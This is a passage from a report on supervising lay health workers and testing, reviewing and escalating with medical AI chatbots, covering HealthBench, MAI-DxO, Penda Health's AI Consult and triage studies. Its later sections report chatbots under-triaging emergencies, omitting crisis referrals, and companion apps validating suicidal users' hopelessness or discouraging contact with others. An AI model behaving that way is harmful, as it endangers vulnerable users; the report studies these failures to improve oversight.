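Murray and colleagues base the model on their experience and did not test it against a shorter course. Aram and colleagues provide some support for it from refugee camps in Iraq, where 12 workers had 56 hours of training and then six months of supervision. In role-plays of the treatment's techniques, nine of the 12 did something harmful before training and eight still did just after it, although the total number of harmful acts fell from 50 to 20. By the end of supervision, none did. The group was very small, and its trainers helped to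 score the role-plays. During supervision, the workers had also practised the skills they had scored badly on, so they may have done worse with real clients than in the final role-plays. Even so, if the programme had stopped at the end of the course, eight of the 12 would have started work while still doing harmful things in role-plays.

The supervised start is expensive, and services tend to cut back on it. In a South African district described in *Challenges and opportunities for implementation and dissemination*, the first counsellors had a supervisor on site for all eight sessions of the treatment until they were competent. When some of them resigned, their replacements learned by working alongside a more experienced counsellor.

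### Chatbots without a fixed task

A general-purpose chatbot has none of these limits by default. Anyone can ask it about a rash, the dose of a drug and a plan for suicide in one conversation, without first being screened by a health assistant. Its developer can instruct it to decline certain subjects or send certain users elsewhere. But the software has to apply those limits during the conversation, and it usually has to rely on what the user says to determine whether she is fifteen, pregnant or drunk.

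Medical software can be limited to a narrow task. A clinic study of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, excluded some patients in advance, and Utah allows an AI system to renew prescriptions only for drugs on a fixed list. Such limits make software easier to test because they reduce what the tester has to check. A counsellor who follows a manual is easier to test than a psychiatrist for the same reason. Someone testing a general chatbot has to guess which of its uses will matter.

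Developers and researchers mostly use three kinds of test. The oldest uses exam questions, which have the same weakness as a written exam for counsellors. Graded conversations are closer to practice. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors helped write the criteria for a good reply. A second model grades the replies. Because each conversation is fixed up to the last message, the test cannot show what a user would do with the reply.

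The third kind uses simulated patients. A striking recent example is Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. In each one, the doctor or the AI has to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. MAI-DxO does this by coordinating several AI agents that debate the possibilities.

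The final version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases, while generalist doctors with reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The second result matters more for everyday care, because the journal cases are chosen for their difficulty and would in practice go to specialists or teams. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the study did not include specialists.

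These large differences are good evidence that the system can work out a diagnosis when it can get the facts. However, EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish effects on patients' health. The 83% average is not a pass mark either, because it treats every wrong answer alike, much as the old ENACT total did. The other 17% could be near misses or overlooked emergencies, and the difference would matter a great deal to a patient. A test built on EQUIP's principle would count dangerous answers separately, and no number of good answers could offset them.

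### From test scores to real users

A worried person typing at home may not know which facts matter, whereas a simulated case has a complete file that supplies the answers. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek care. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home.

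The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than people without them. Users left out details that the model needed, and they did not always accept the right condition when a model suggested it. Tests with simulated users did not predict how badly the real users would do.

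The participants were acting out a scenario, and real illness might have made them more careful. The models date from 2024, and current ones diagnose much better, but the older models already diagnosed well in this study. The problems arose in the exchange between model and user. A newer model will help if it is better at drawing out what the user has left unsaid, and only a test with real people can show whether it is. The pilot cases are the equivalent of the apprenticeship model. They come after the role-plays because an actor with a script is easier to counsel than a client.

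### When the software changes

A counsellor's skills may fade after she passes a test, and Pedersen and colleagues want trainees tested again after three, six and twelve months to find out how much. A chatbot can change far more suddenly, because a company can alter the underlying model, the standing instructions or the documents it draws on overnight and keep the same name. Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders, gave dieting advice after its vendor had altered it.

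A test result therefore holds only for the version, the instructions and the kinds of patient in the test. According to IT之家, MAI-DxO's gains came largely from improvements in the underlying model, and it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital that bought the system for its 83% accuracy and then ran it on a cheaper model would not know how accurate it was. Instructions can matter as much as the version. If a company told its chatbot to keep replies short, the chatbot might leave out the question about suicide. Good results with English-speaking adults are also little evidence of how a chatbot would do with a teenager writing in Konkani, one of the languages of the Goa trials.

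Defenders of medical AI can fairly reply that a company can retest software on thousands of cases after every change, which no human could sit through. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, each role-play took ten minutes and needed an actor and a trained rater, and one role-play reveals little about how often a counsellor would miss a suicidal client. A company can present the same client to its chatbot in 3,000 different wordings. If the chatbot recognises the danger every time, its true miss rate on such cases is probably below about 1 in 1,000, by a statistical rule of thumb for events that never occur in a sample. No lay counsellor has had to meet such a standard, and for errors that testers can anticipate, retesting may well make software safer than a lay counsellor.

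The reply is weaker for errors that nobody thought to test for. Three thousand versions of one imagined client reflect only one idea of what a suicidal person might write, and a developer who adjusts the software until it passes a known set of cases may improve little else. New cases from real conversations would help, as would a set that the developer never sees. Someone must also run the tests before each release, because a fault in a new version can reach every user the same day, whereas a counsellor's fault affects only her own clients. A clinic that uses another company's chatbot can do this only if the company announces each change in advance and lets the clinic keep the old version until the new one has passed.

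## How supervisors review health workers' cases, and where software helps

Case review begins once a worker has her own patients. Most supervisors review only a small share of a worker's cases, usually after the patient has gone home, so later patients stand to gain most from the review.

### A review session

In the South African trial among women with HIV, as Rabie and colleagues describe it, the health worker fills in a checklist after every session, noting which parts of the treatment she covered and what she found difficult. Her supervisor, a clinical psychologist, reads a selection of the checklists and listens to a random tenth of the session recordings, plus any that the worker wants her to hear. The supervisor scores the worker's skills on a version of the ENACT scale and notes what to raise at their weekly meeting.

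Comparing the checklist with the recording is useful because workers can't always tell what went wrong. One worker wrote that her client had been very emotional. On the recording, the supervisor noticed that the worker herself seemed uncomfortable when the client talked about her trauma. The supervisor used the supervision session to teach the worker how to handle strong emotion.

Workers also raise problems themselves. The treatment included a role-play in which the client practised telling someone that she had HIV, and some women refused. A worker marked the exercise as incomplete and explained why, then worked out with the supervisor how to approach it with that client.

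Sometimes a review changes the plan for everyone. About four months into the study, the supervisor noticed that the workers were following the manual so closely in the monthly follow-up sessions that they might be neglecting their own clinical skills. She arranged a meeting with the treatment's developer and the lead researchers, where a specialist encouraged the workers to choose topics to suit each woman.

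The workers also need support, because many come from communities like their clients' and hear about violence every week. Besides the monthly emotional support session, they could message the team or one another at any time.

Reviews of care for physical illness rely more on watching. *Experiences in Improving the Quality of Community-Based Fever Management* reports that supervisors in Madagascar, Malawi and Mali use a checklist while they observe a community health worker with a sick child. They also check her forms, registers and supplies. A supervisor who watches can see whether the worker really counted the child's breaths, which a register can't show. But a worker who knows someone is watching will probably take more care than usual.

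A programme on the edge of Bamako, Mali's capital, has a partial answer to that. *Improving Community Health Worker performance by using a personalised feedback dashboard* (Whidden, Kayentao and colleagues, 2018) describes monthly sessions of about three hours. The supervisor first spends at least an hour visiting households without the worker, asking how often the worker comes and what she does. Then the supervisor watches her work for an hour, and the two talk privately for about 45 minutes. The worker knows the date in advance but not which streets the supervisor will choose.

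### Expert, group and peer review

An expert can review workers' cases one worker at a time or in a group, or a service can train experienced workers to supervise their colleagues. The main argument for groups is that they take less time. In the Mali programme, each supervisor oversaw 15 to 20 workers and had no other job. Individual sessions took each supervisor 45 to 60 hours a month, while weekly two-hour group meetings took about eight. But supervisors can't watch a worker examine a child in a group meeting, so the programme used both.

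People who had run programmes with expert-led groups told Kemp and colleagues that differences in gender and status made it hard for workers to speak up. Specialists in poorer countries tend to be high-status men, while the workers they supervise are often women of lower status. One programme manager had seen peers contribute more when the expert was out of the room. Several projects also used WhatsApp groups, in which workers answered one another's questions and a supervisor stepped in when necessary.

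Peer supervision may be cheaper, but good peer supervisors take time to train. Pallikkuth, Kumar and colleagues tested it at a charity in Kerala, India (*Design and Evaluation of Peer Supervision for Community Mental Health Workers*, 2023). Two experienced lay workers each supervised six colleagues and were supposed to meet each one for at least an hour a week. The two supervisors had six years of supervised fieldwork and three years' training in supervision from a senior clinical psychologist.

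In interviews, participants described better performance and emotional support. This is weak evidence that care improved, because the study had no comparison group and nobody scored the workers' sessions.

| Format | Example | Frequency | Workers per supervisor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual review by experts | Healthy Activity Program, Goa | Twice a month | About 2 | Specialists' time |
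| Individual visits by a full-time supervisor | Bamako, Mali | Monthly, for about 3 hours | 15 to 20 | 45 to 60 hours of a supervisor's month |
| Group meetings | Bamako, Mali | Weekly, for about 2 hours | 15 to 20 | About 8 hours of a supervisor's month |
| Peer review | Kerala, India | Weekly, for at least an hour | 6 | About 24 hours of an experienced worker's month, after long training |

There is little data on what supervision costs. Rowe, Ross-Degnan and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices*, could calculate the cost of a supervision visit for only five studies of professional health workers. The median was $46 per worker per visit, with a range of $10 to $343. For lay workers, the only figure was $77, from a 1992 study in Paraguay. These figures don't compare expert, group and peer review, so a health ministry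 can't use them to estimate what it would save by switching from one to another.

### How much supervision improves care

The trials of lay counselling could not separate the effect of supervision from that of the rest of the service, but some studies of other kinds of care can. In *Effectiveness of strategies to improve health-care provider practices*, Rowe, Rowe and colleagues (2018) reviewed 337 studies from low- and middle-income countries. For each, they calculated how much more the workers improved than a comparison group did, or than expected from earlier trends. The measures were mostly percentages, such as the share of patients who received the right treatment.

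Among professionals such as nurses and doctors, supervision alone led to a median improvement of 14.8 percentage points, enough to take a clinic from treating 40% of its patients correctly to about 55%. Training alone led to an improvement of 10.3 points, and training with supervision led to 18.0. Printed guidance led to an improvement of 1.4 points, and technology alone, such as text-message reminders or computerised decision aids, led to 1.0.

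Supervision looks much less valuable in another of the review's analyses. Rowe and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what each component added across all the strategies, many of which combined several components. Supervision added only 1.0 point, with a margin of error that included zero, while training added 6.4 points. Group problem solving, in which staff work together on a weakness in their care, added 13.6 points.

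The 2022 analysis by Rowe and colleagues, which separated routine supervision from related methods such as audits, suggests an explanation. Routine supervision improved practice by a median of 10.7 points when workers received no other help, but by only 4.1 points when it was added to other help. It also tended to improve practice more among workers who started from a lower level. Supervision may therefore matter most for workers with little other support, including many lay workers.

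In the same analysis, improvements were 14 to 21 points larger where supervisors worked through problems with staff, and 9 to 12 points larger where the supervisors were themselves supervised. Training supervisors or giving them a checklist made no clear difference. These findings are exploratory and come from studies with a high risk of bias, and programmes that supervise their supervisors may also be better run in other ways.

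It is also unclear how often supervisors should visit. Among professionals, more visits were not associated with more improvement, perhaps because supervisors return most often to struggling clinics. In the only direct comparison, which was among lay workers, monthly visits did 7.5 points better than visits every two months.

There is much less evidence on lay workers. Rowe and colleagues found only four eligible studies for the 2022 analysis, whose results were too varied to summarise. An earlier review, *Supervising community health workers in low-income countries*, found 22 papers on the effects of supervision, two of which were about community health workers and one of which was of high quality.

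Two trials from Pakistan have since added to this. *Does supportive supervision intervention improve community health worker knowledge and practices* reports on a programme for Lady Health Workers and their supervisors. Over time, the workers became better at assessing dehydration, counting breaths and choosing the right treatment for children with diarrhoea or pneumonia, and the supervisors gave more written feedback. The paper also cites a study from Guinea-Bissau in which the benefits of training had begun to fade after three months, so there is good reason to keep reviewing cases after a course ends.

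In the Mali trial, Whidden and colleagues tested the effect of adding a dashboard to supervision, so the results are not evidence for supervision itself. They randomly assigned 148 community health workers to two groups that had the same monthly and weekly sessions with the same supervisors. The only difference was that supervisors used the dashboard, a printed chart, in their private talks with half the workers. It showed how many homes the worker had visited, how many sick young children she had treated within 24 hours, and how many she had treated without any of 23 possible errors. It also showed the best performer's figures beside hers.

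With the dashboard, workers made about 40 more home visits a month, but the quality and speed of their care did not improve significantly more than the other group's. Numerical feedback can therefore lead supervised workers to do more visits. The trial may understate the benefit, because supervisors could use what they learned from the dashboards with workers in both groups.

Both groups improved. The share of children treated without error rose from 50% before the dashboards to 67% afterwards, and monthly home visits rose from 294 to 522. Close supervision may explain much of this improvement, but there was no unsupervised group to test that against. Some errors were beyond the workers' control. Children with diarrhoea went without zinc because the whole country had run out of it, and software that counted errors automatically would have recorded this as the worker's mistake.

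There is fair evidence that supervision moderately improves professionals' practice, at least over the roughly six months that most studies lasted. There is little good evidence on lay workers. These reviews measured workers' practice, so they provide less evidence about patients' health.

### Physician associates in England

Supervision can fall behind when a role grows quickly, and England's physician associates are a well-documented example. Unlike lay workers, most have a science degree and a two-year postgraduate qualification. They take histories, examine patients and suggest treatment under a doctor's supervision. *The Leng review* (2025), a government-commissioned inquiry led by Professor Gillian Leng, reports that hospitals and other secondary care services employed the equivalent of about 100 full-time physician associates in 2015 and over 1,600 in March 2025. In general practice,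 the number rose from fewer than 20 to a peak of more than 2,000.

The associate role depended on supervision, but Leng found that doctors did not appear to have been trained in it or given time for it. Some services used associates to fill gaps in doctors' rotas without making sure anyone could supervise them properly. Resident doctors, who are qualified but still training, were often unsure who should sign off the associates' work, and some felt they were informally doing it themselves. Associates cannot prescribe, so a resident might have to sign a prescription for a patient they had not assessed.

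In the review's survey, 90% of associates were very or extremely confident in the supervision they received. Only 33% of consultants, 32% of GPs and 7% of resident doctors felt the same. The dispute over the role was already bitter and probably influenced the answers on both sides. Even so, the gap shows the risk of judging supervision by asking only the people who receive it, as the Kerala study did.

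It is uncertain whether patients were harmed as a result. Leng considered the research on safety limited and inconclusive. Doctors said supervisors regularly caught potential incidents, but she could not verify their accounts. Relatives of patients who had died said they would have sought more help if they had known no doctor had been consulted.

Anaesthesia associates, a much smaller group, had clearer supervision arrangements. In most hospitals that employ them, one consultant supervises two associates, each running an operating list. Of their current supervisors, 62% were very or extremely confident in the arrangements, compared with 45% of physician associates' supervisors.

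Proper supervision also reduces the saving from employing associates, so a service that counts only the difference in salary between a doctor and an associate will overestimate what it saves. *The Leng review* cites a study that found the two-to-one arrangement would pay for itself only if each associate earned less than £40,000 a year, and the National Health Service pays them more than that. The study left out other benefits, such as the associates' help caring for patients before and around an operation.

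Leng recommended that each associate have a named doctor as supervisor, and that doctors get training and extra time to supervise. She also recommended that associates not see patients with new, undiagnosed problems except under national protocols, and that they spend two years in hospitals before working in general practice. The health secretary, Streeting (2025), accepted all 18 recommendations on the day she published them. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, called the review an inadequate response to a patient safety scandal (Ireland, 2025, *PAs and AAs 'should be renamed assistants'*).

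### What a supervisor can catch

Even a supervisor with enough time can miss most errors if he reviews only some of the cases. Suppose a health worker makes an error in 8% of her cases. Her supervisor reviews one case in five, chosen at random and early enough to correct any errors, and he spots 70% of the errors in those cases. These numbers are invented but not especially pessimistic.

In 1,000 cases the worker makes 80 errors. About 16 of them are in cases that the supervisor reviews, and he catches 11 of those, or 14% of all the errors (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). The other 69 patients still get the wrong care, so review lowers the share of cases that go wrong from 8% to 6.9%.

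Getting better at spotting errors would not help the supervisor much. Even if he caught every error in the cases he reviewed, 6.4% of all cases would still go wrong. Reviewing every case at his current accuracy would lower that to 2.4%, but it would take five times as long, and a service with that much time available might not have needed the health worker.

Now suppose the worker learns from these discussions and her error rate falls from 8% to 6%. She makes 20 fewer errors in her next 1,000 cases, which is nearly twice the number the supervisor caught. If he keeps reviewing one case in five, 5.2% of cases still go wrong.

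Choosing the cases well can help as much. Suppose her error rate stays at 8%, but she brings the supervisor the 20% of her cases that worry her most, and these include half of her errors. He then catches 28 of the 80 errors in every 1,000 cases, and again 5.2% of cases go wrong. This works only if she will show him her doubtful cases, and a worker who expects to be punished will bring the ones that went well. Occasional review therefore protects patients mainly by improving the worker's later work and making her more willing to ask for help.

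### Reviewing an AI's cases

A clinic that replaces the worker with a chatbot can review its conversations in the same way. Catching 70% of the errors in a fifth of the cases would again intercept 14% of all errors, although clinicians may be better or worse at spotting an AI's errors than a colleague's. The larger difference is that a chatbot will generally keep missing a warning sign until someone changes the software, whereas a counsellor who hears on Friday that she missed one can listen for it on Monday. Often only the chatbot's developer can make that change, and the clinic's psychologist can report the fault but can't make the company fix it.

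If the company does fix it, the review may do more good than any conversation with a counsellor, because the correction reaches every user and isn't lost when a staff member resigns. Software may also repeat the same mistake often enough for a modest sample to reveal it. A random sample of 200 conversations has a 98% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs in 2% of all conversations, but only an 18% chance for a fault that occurs once in 1,000.

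So whether reviewing an AI's cases is worthwhile depends a good deal on what the clinic can do about the results. It may be able to change the software's instructions, or have a contract that requires the developer to fix serious faults by a deadline. It can also restrict the software or stop using it. A clinic that can do none of these things gets only the 14%.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a group of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses software to review its staff's work. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which Penda built into its electronic medical record.

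Each time an officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks it. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines. A green tick means the software found no concern. A yellow bell signals advice, which the officer can choose not to open. A red alert appears on the screen, and she must acknowledge it before continuing, but she still makes every decision.

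AI Consult checks every visit while the patient is still there, which would be too expensive to do with human supervisors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that running the model costs four US cents per patient. A typical supervision visit in the older studies cost $46, which would pay for running the model on more than 1,000 Penda patients. The four cents do not cover building the tool or paying the staff who maintain it.

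In the first large study, Korom and colleagues compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

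In a later randomised trial, reported in 2026, Agweyu and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed about 9,300 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The researchers then adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, which mattered because the two groups had divided their work differently among the clinics. After the adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

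The officers with the tool did write better notes, and a panel was more likely to judge their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. This may explain why the two studies differ, because the doctors who counted errors in the first study saw only the records and may have mistaken some of the improvement in writing for better care. Or the care may really have improved, but in ways that seldom affect patients with minor infections within two weeks. The trial was too small to show which explanation is right.

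It also found that officers often failed to act on good advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified. A supervisor could help by finding out whether an officer ignored an alert because she disagreed with it, lacked the drug or was in a hurry.

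The tool has helped in individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports on a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart problem. But the software can't listen to a baby's chest, so it depended on her examination. If she had not put the stethoscope in the right place, the record would have looked normal.

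Penda's human supervisors still had to check the software and adjust it. Officers had to ask an earlier version for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The clinical quality team reviewed 100 of those cases and found no harmful advice, but in many of them officers had ignored good advice. In testing, the new version issued too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories. The team relaxed that standard because meeting it would have changed the officers' work too much, but kept the red alert for missing vital signs such as temperature. The tool's effect grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use it.

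Penda therefore had some of the power that most clinics lack. It could rewrite the instructions and switch to another model, but it could not alter GPT-4o itself.

There are signs that the officers learned too. During the first study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Similar improvement made occasional review worthwhile in the example of the 8% error rate. Some of the drop may only reflect fuller records, because officers could avoid certain alerts by entering measurements they had previously left out.

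### Chatbots for workers and supervisors

ASHABot uses a collection of approved material to answer WhatsApp questions from ASHAs, the community health workers who serve India's villages. When it has no answer, it passes the question to nurses who supervise the workers, and uses their replies to answer the worker and add to the collection. The nurses also observe the workers and review their cases.

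In interviews with workers and supervisors, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) found that ASHAs used the chatbot for basic or sensitive questions that they were reluctant to ask a supervisor. This is useful because status often keeps workers quiet in meetings, but a supervisor who never hears the basic questions may not realise what a worker doesn't know. A regular summary of the questions, without names, would show supervisors some of these gaps. The workers treated the chatbot as an authority, while the supervisors worried about the extra work and about being held responsible for their answers.

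In Zanzibar, a chatbot assists the supervisors of community health workers. Its advice goes to the supervisor first, so she can discard bad advice before it reaches a worker. She still has to visit workers, watch them and decide what to raise. But if she trusts the chatbot too readily, one wrong answer can spread to all the workers she supervises. An evaluation should therefore measure the care workers give as well as the supervisors' opinion of the tool.

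### Automated fidelity scoring

Software can also take over part of the psychologist's listening. It transcribes a recorded session and estimates how closely the counsellor followed the treatment, or how well she used basic skills. Xiao and colleagues (2015) built a system that rated counsellors' empathy from recordings of drug and alcohol counselling, using human ratings as the standard. A service could score every session this way, whereas supervisors in the South African trial and the Healthy Activity Program listened to roughly a tenth of theirs.

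Such scores are probably most useful for choosing which recordings a supervisor should hear. In the example, the supervisor caught far more errors when half of them were in the cases he saw. Good scoring software could have the same effect, even if the worker doesn't know which of her cases went badly. A supervisor would still need to hear some recordings chosen at random, because the software will give high scores to sessions with faults it can't detect. People also have to provide the ratings that the software learns from, check it in each new language, and talk to the counsellor about what to do differently.

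A high score should not become the goal, either. The South African workers who followed the manual too closely in their follow-up sessions would have scored well on a scale that rewarded covering all the material, but their supervisor listened to those sessions and concluded that they needed to follow the manual less closely.

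## How difficult cases reach a more skilled clinician

Case review usually comes too late for the patient whose case the supervisor is reviewing. A patient who is in danger now needs escalation, and three things have to happen in turn for that to work. The provider has to notice the danger, the case has to get to someone more skilled, and that person has to act in time. The chance that a patient in danger gets help is the product of three probabilities:

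P(help) = P(noticed) × P(passed on, if noticed) × P(answered in time, if passed on)

Suppose a service notices 90% of its dangerous cases, 60% of those reach a clinician, and the clinician responds in time to 80% of those. Then only 43% of patients in danger get help in time (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432). Perfect detection would raise the figure to 48%, while passing on 90% of the noticed cases would raise it to 65%. Most of the patients who miss out in this example were noticed but never reached a clinician, and a test of how often software recognises an emergency would not measure that failure.

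### Danger signs in sick children

In integrated community case management, community health workers treat malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea in children under five, at home or in the village. A worker must refer any child with even one danger sign to a health facility, whatever she thinks the illness is. The signs that WHO and UNICEF teach include convulsions, vomiting everything, being unable to drink or feed, unusual sleepiness, and a chest that draws in as the child breathes. Other signs are simple thresholds, such as seven days of fever, or a red reading on a tape around the upper arm, which indicates severe malnutrition. When she refers a child, the worker gives a first dose of treatment if she can, writes a note for the facility and helps the family work out how to get there.

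A worker can apply this rule without making a diagnosis, but she has to check for every sign. *Testing a simplified tool and training package* reports that in the Democratic Republic of Congo, workers in the comparison group checked for all the relevant danger signs in 26% of children, while workers given the simplified tool and its training did so in 63%. Among children who had a danger sign, the comparison group correctly referred 7 of 14, and the group with the simplified tool correctly referred 20 of 23. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a better tool and better training can prevent many missed referrals.

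Other programmes show similar gaps. *Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria*, a review, found three studies that measured the share of severe cases workers correctly referred, which ranged from 29% to 70%. In rural Uganda, workers referred 78% of the 229 children in whom they recorded a danger sign between 2014 and 2018, according to *Management of children with danger signs in integrated community case management care*. That figure excludes children whose danger signs workers missed or did not record, so it doesn't measure how often workers recognise danger signs.

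The family then has to travel to the facility. Across the six studies in the malaria review that measured this, a median of 67% of referred patients reached one. *A systematic review of community-to-facility neonatal referral completion rates* found a median of 74% for newborns, with a range from 34% to 97%. Distance may explain some of the range. In an urban settlement in South Africa, 95% of the mothers interviewed for *Assessment of the uptake of neonatal and young infant referrals* had gone, or 87% if ten who denied having been referred are counted as not going.

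Families also seem to judge for themselves whether the trip is worth making. In a study from Sierra Leone in the malaria review, about 90% of patients referred with severe malaria went to the health centre, but only 1% of those referred after a negative malaria test did.

Combining the Congolese figures with the malaria review's median gives a rough estimate of how many endangered children would reach a facility. If half are correctly referred and 67% of families complete the trip, about a third would get there. With the better tool, 58% would. The figures come from different countries, and they don't cover whether anyone at the facility had the time and the drugs to treat the child. Completed referrals are difficult to monitor, as English, Miller and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring iCCM referral systems*, so programmes often don't know their own numbers.

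### A lay counsellor's questions about suicide

Suicidal intent has no visible sign like chest indrawing, so a counsellor has to ask about it. WHO's manual for Problem Management Plus gives her a short set of questions. She asks whether the client has had serious thoughts of ending their life, or a plan to, in the past month. If so, she asks what they are and what the client has done about them. Then she asks whether the client plans to end their life in the next two weeks. If the client says yes, she must contact her supervisor immediately and stay with the client. She also calls the supervisor if the client is unsure.

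The threshold for referral is an intention to act on suicidal thoughts soon. Most clients with suicidal thoughts therefore stay in counselling, where they may get better, and the supervisor has time for the most urgent cases. If the counsellors in the MANAS trial had sent every client with a passing thought of death to the visiting psychiatrist, he would have had little time for anyone else. The Friendship Bench instead referred clients to a psychologist based on a questionnaire score.

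Each service has to decide who answers the telephone when a helper calls. It also has to time how long its supervisors take to respond, because an instruction to act "immediately" doesn't guarantee that they will. Even if nobody answers for twenty minutes, the helper is in the room with the client and knows she is in danger.

### Whether chatbots recognise medical emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises consumers on their symptoms. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a test using 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the right advice was to go to an emergency department.

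The 64 answers came from only four cases, two of worsening asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one of these errors, ChatGPT Health identified a blood gas reading as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such error in 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. So it seems to do worse with illnesses that are dangerous because of how they are likely to progress.

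The test also required a choice between four letters and did not allow clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same four emergencies. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, and 21% when they used the same rewritten cases but asked for a single letter.

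In most of the prose answers scored as misses, the advice was to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scoring put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. A doctor who audited a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma cases had to count as emergencies.

The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Still, advice such as "go now if your reading is high" relies partly on a sick person, who may not own a meter, to recognize the emergency. A triage nurse would wait for the reading. A chatbot can do the same if the user sends the reading in a second message, but none of these tests allowed one.

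Two larger tests produced lower rates. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on psychiatric cases. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies and reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots through their public websites in July 2026. Fifty of the questions called for emergency care.

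| Test | Chatbots | Emergencies tested | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 64 answers on 4 cases | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models, original format | 48 answers on the same 4 cases | 17% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models, patient's wording and prose answers | 48 answers on the same 4 cases | 50% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 models | 415 answers on 28 cases | 5.5% |
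| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 questions | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 questions | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | 50 questions | 22% |

Models released since then may do better. But in all these tests, the first message contained the important facts. The messages in the psychiatric test typically ran to more than 500 words and included every relevant detail, and few frightened people would write such a message. Real users in the British experiment with written scenarios left such details out, so a service would probably notice a smaller share of emergencies than the models did in these tests.

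### Whether chatbots recognise suicidal users

When someone says plainly that they are thinking of suicide, current chatbots almost always recommend help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. Each conversation began with an explicit statement, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. The first reply included a referral in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line.

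Other tests had worse results, probably because their simulated users were less direct or the conversations ran longer. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME, reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) appears to describe the same study, by the company Scale AI. In that study, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the distress but gave no referral in about 35% of conversations, and they failed most often in longer ones.

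How safely a chatbot responds to suicidal users depends on the product as well as the model. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between chatbots and simulated users who were thinking about suicide or planning it. They counted harmful behaviours such as validating hopeless beliefs, playing down the danger or discouraging contact with other people. At least five instances occurred in 58% to 95% of conversations with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, depending on the app and how far the user's plans had gone. The range was 65% to 100% for Grok 4.3, 28% to 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% to 23% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. An OpenAI model scored the conversations, which may have favoured GPT-5.5, but this is unlikely to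 explain gaps this wide.

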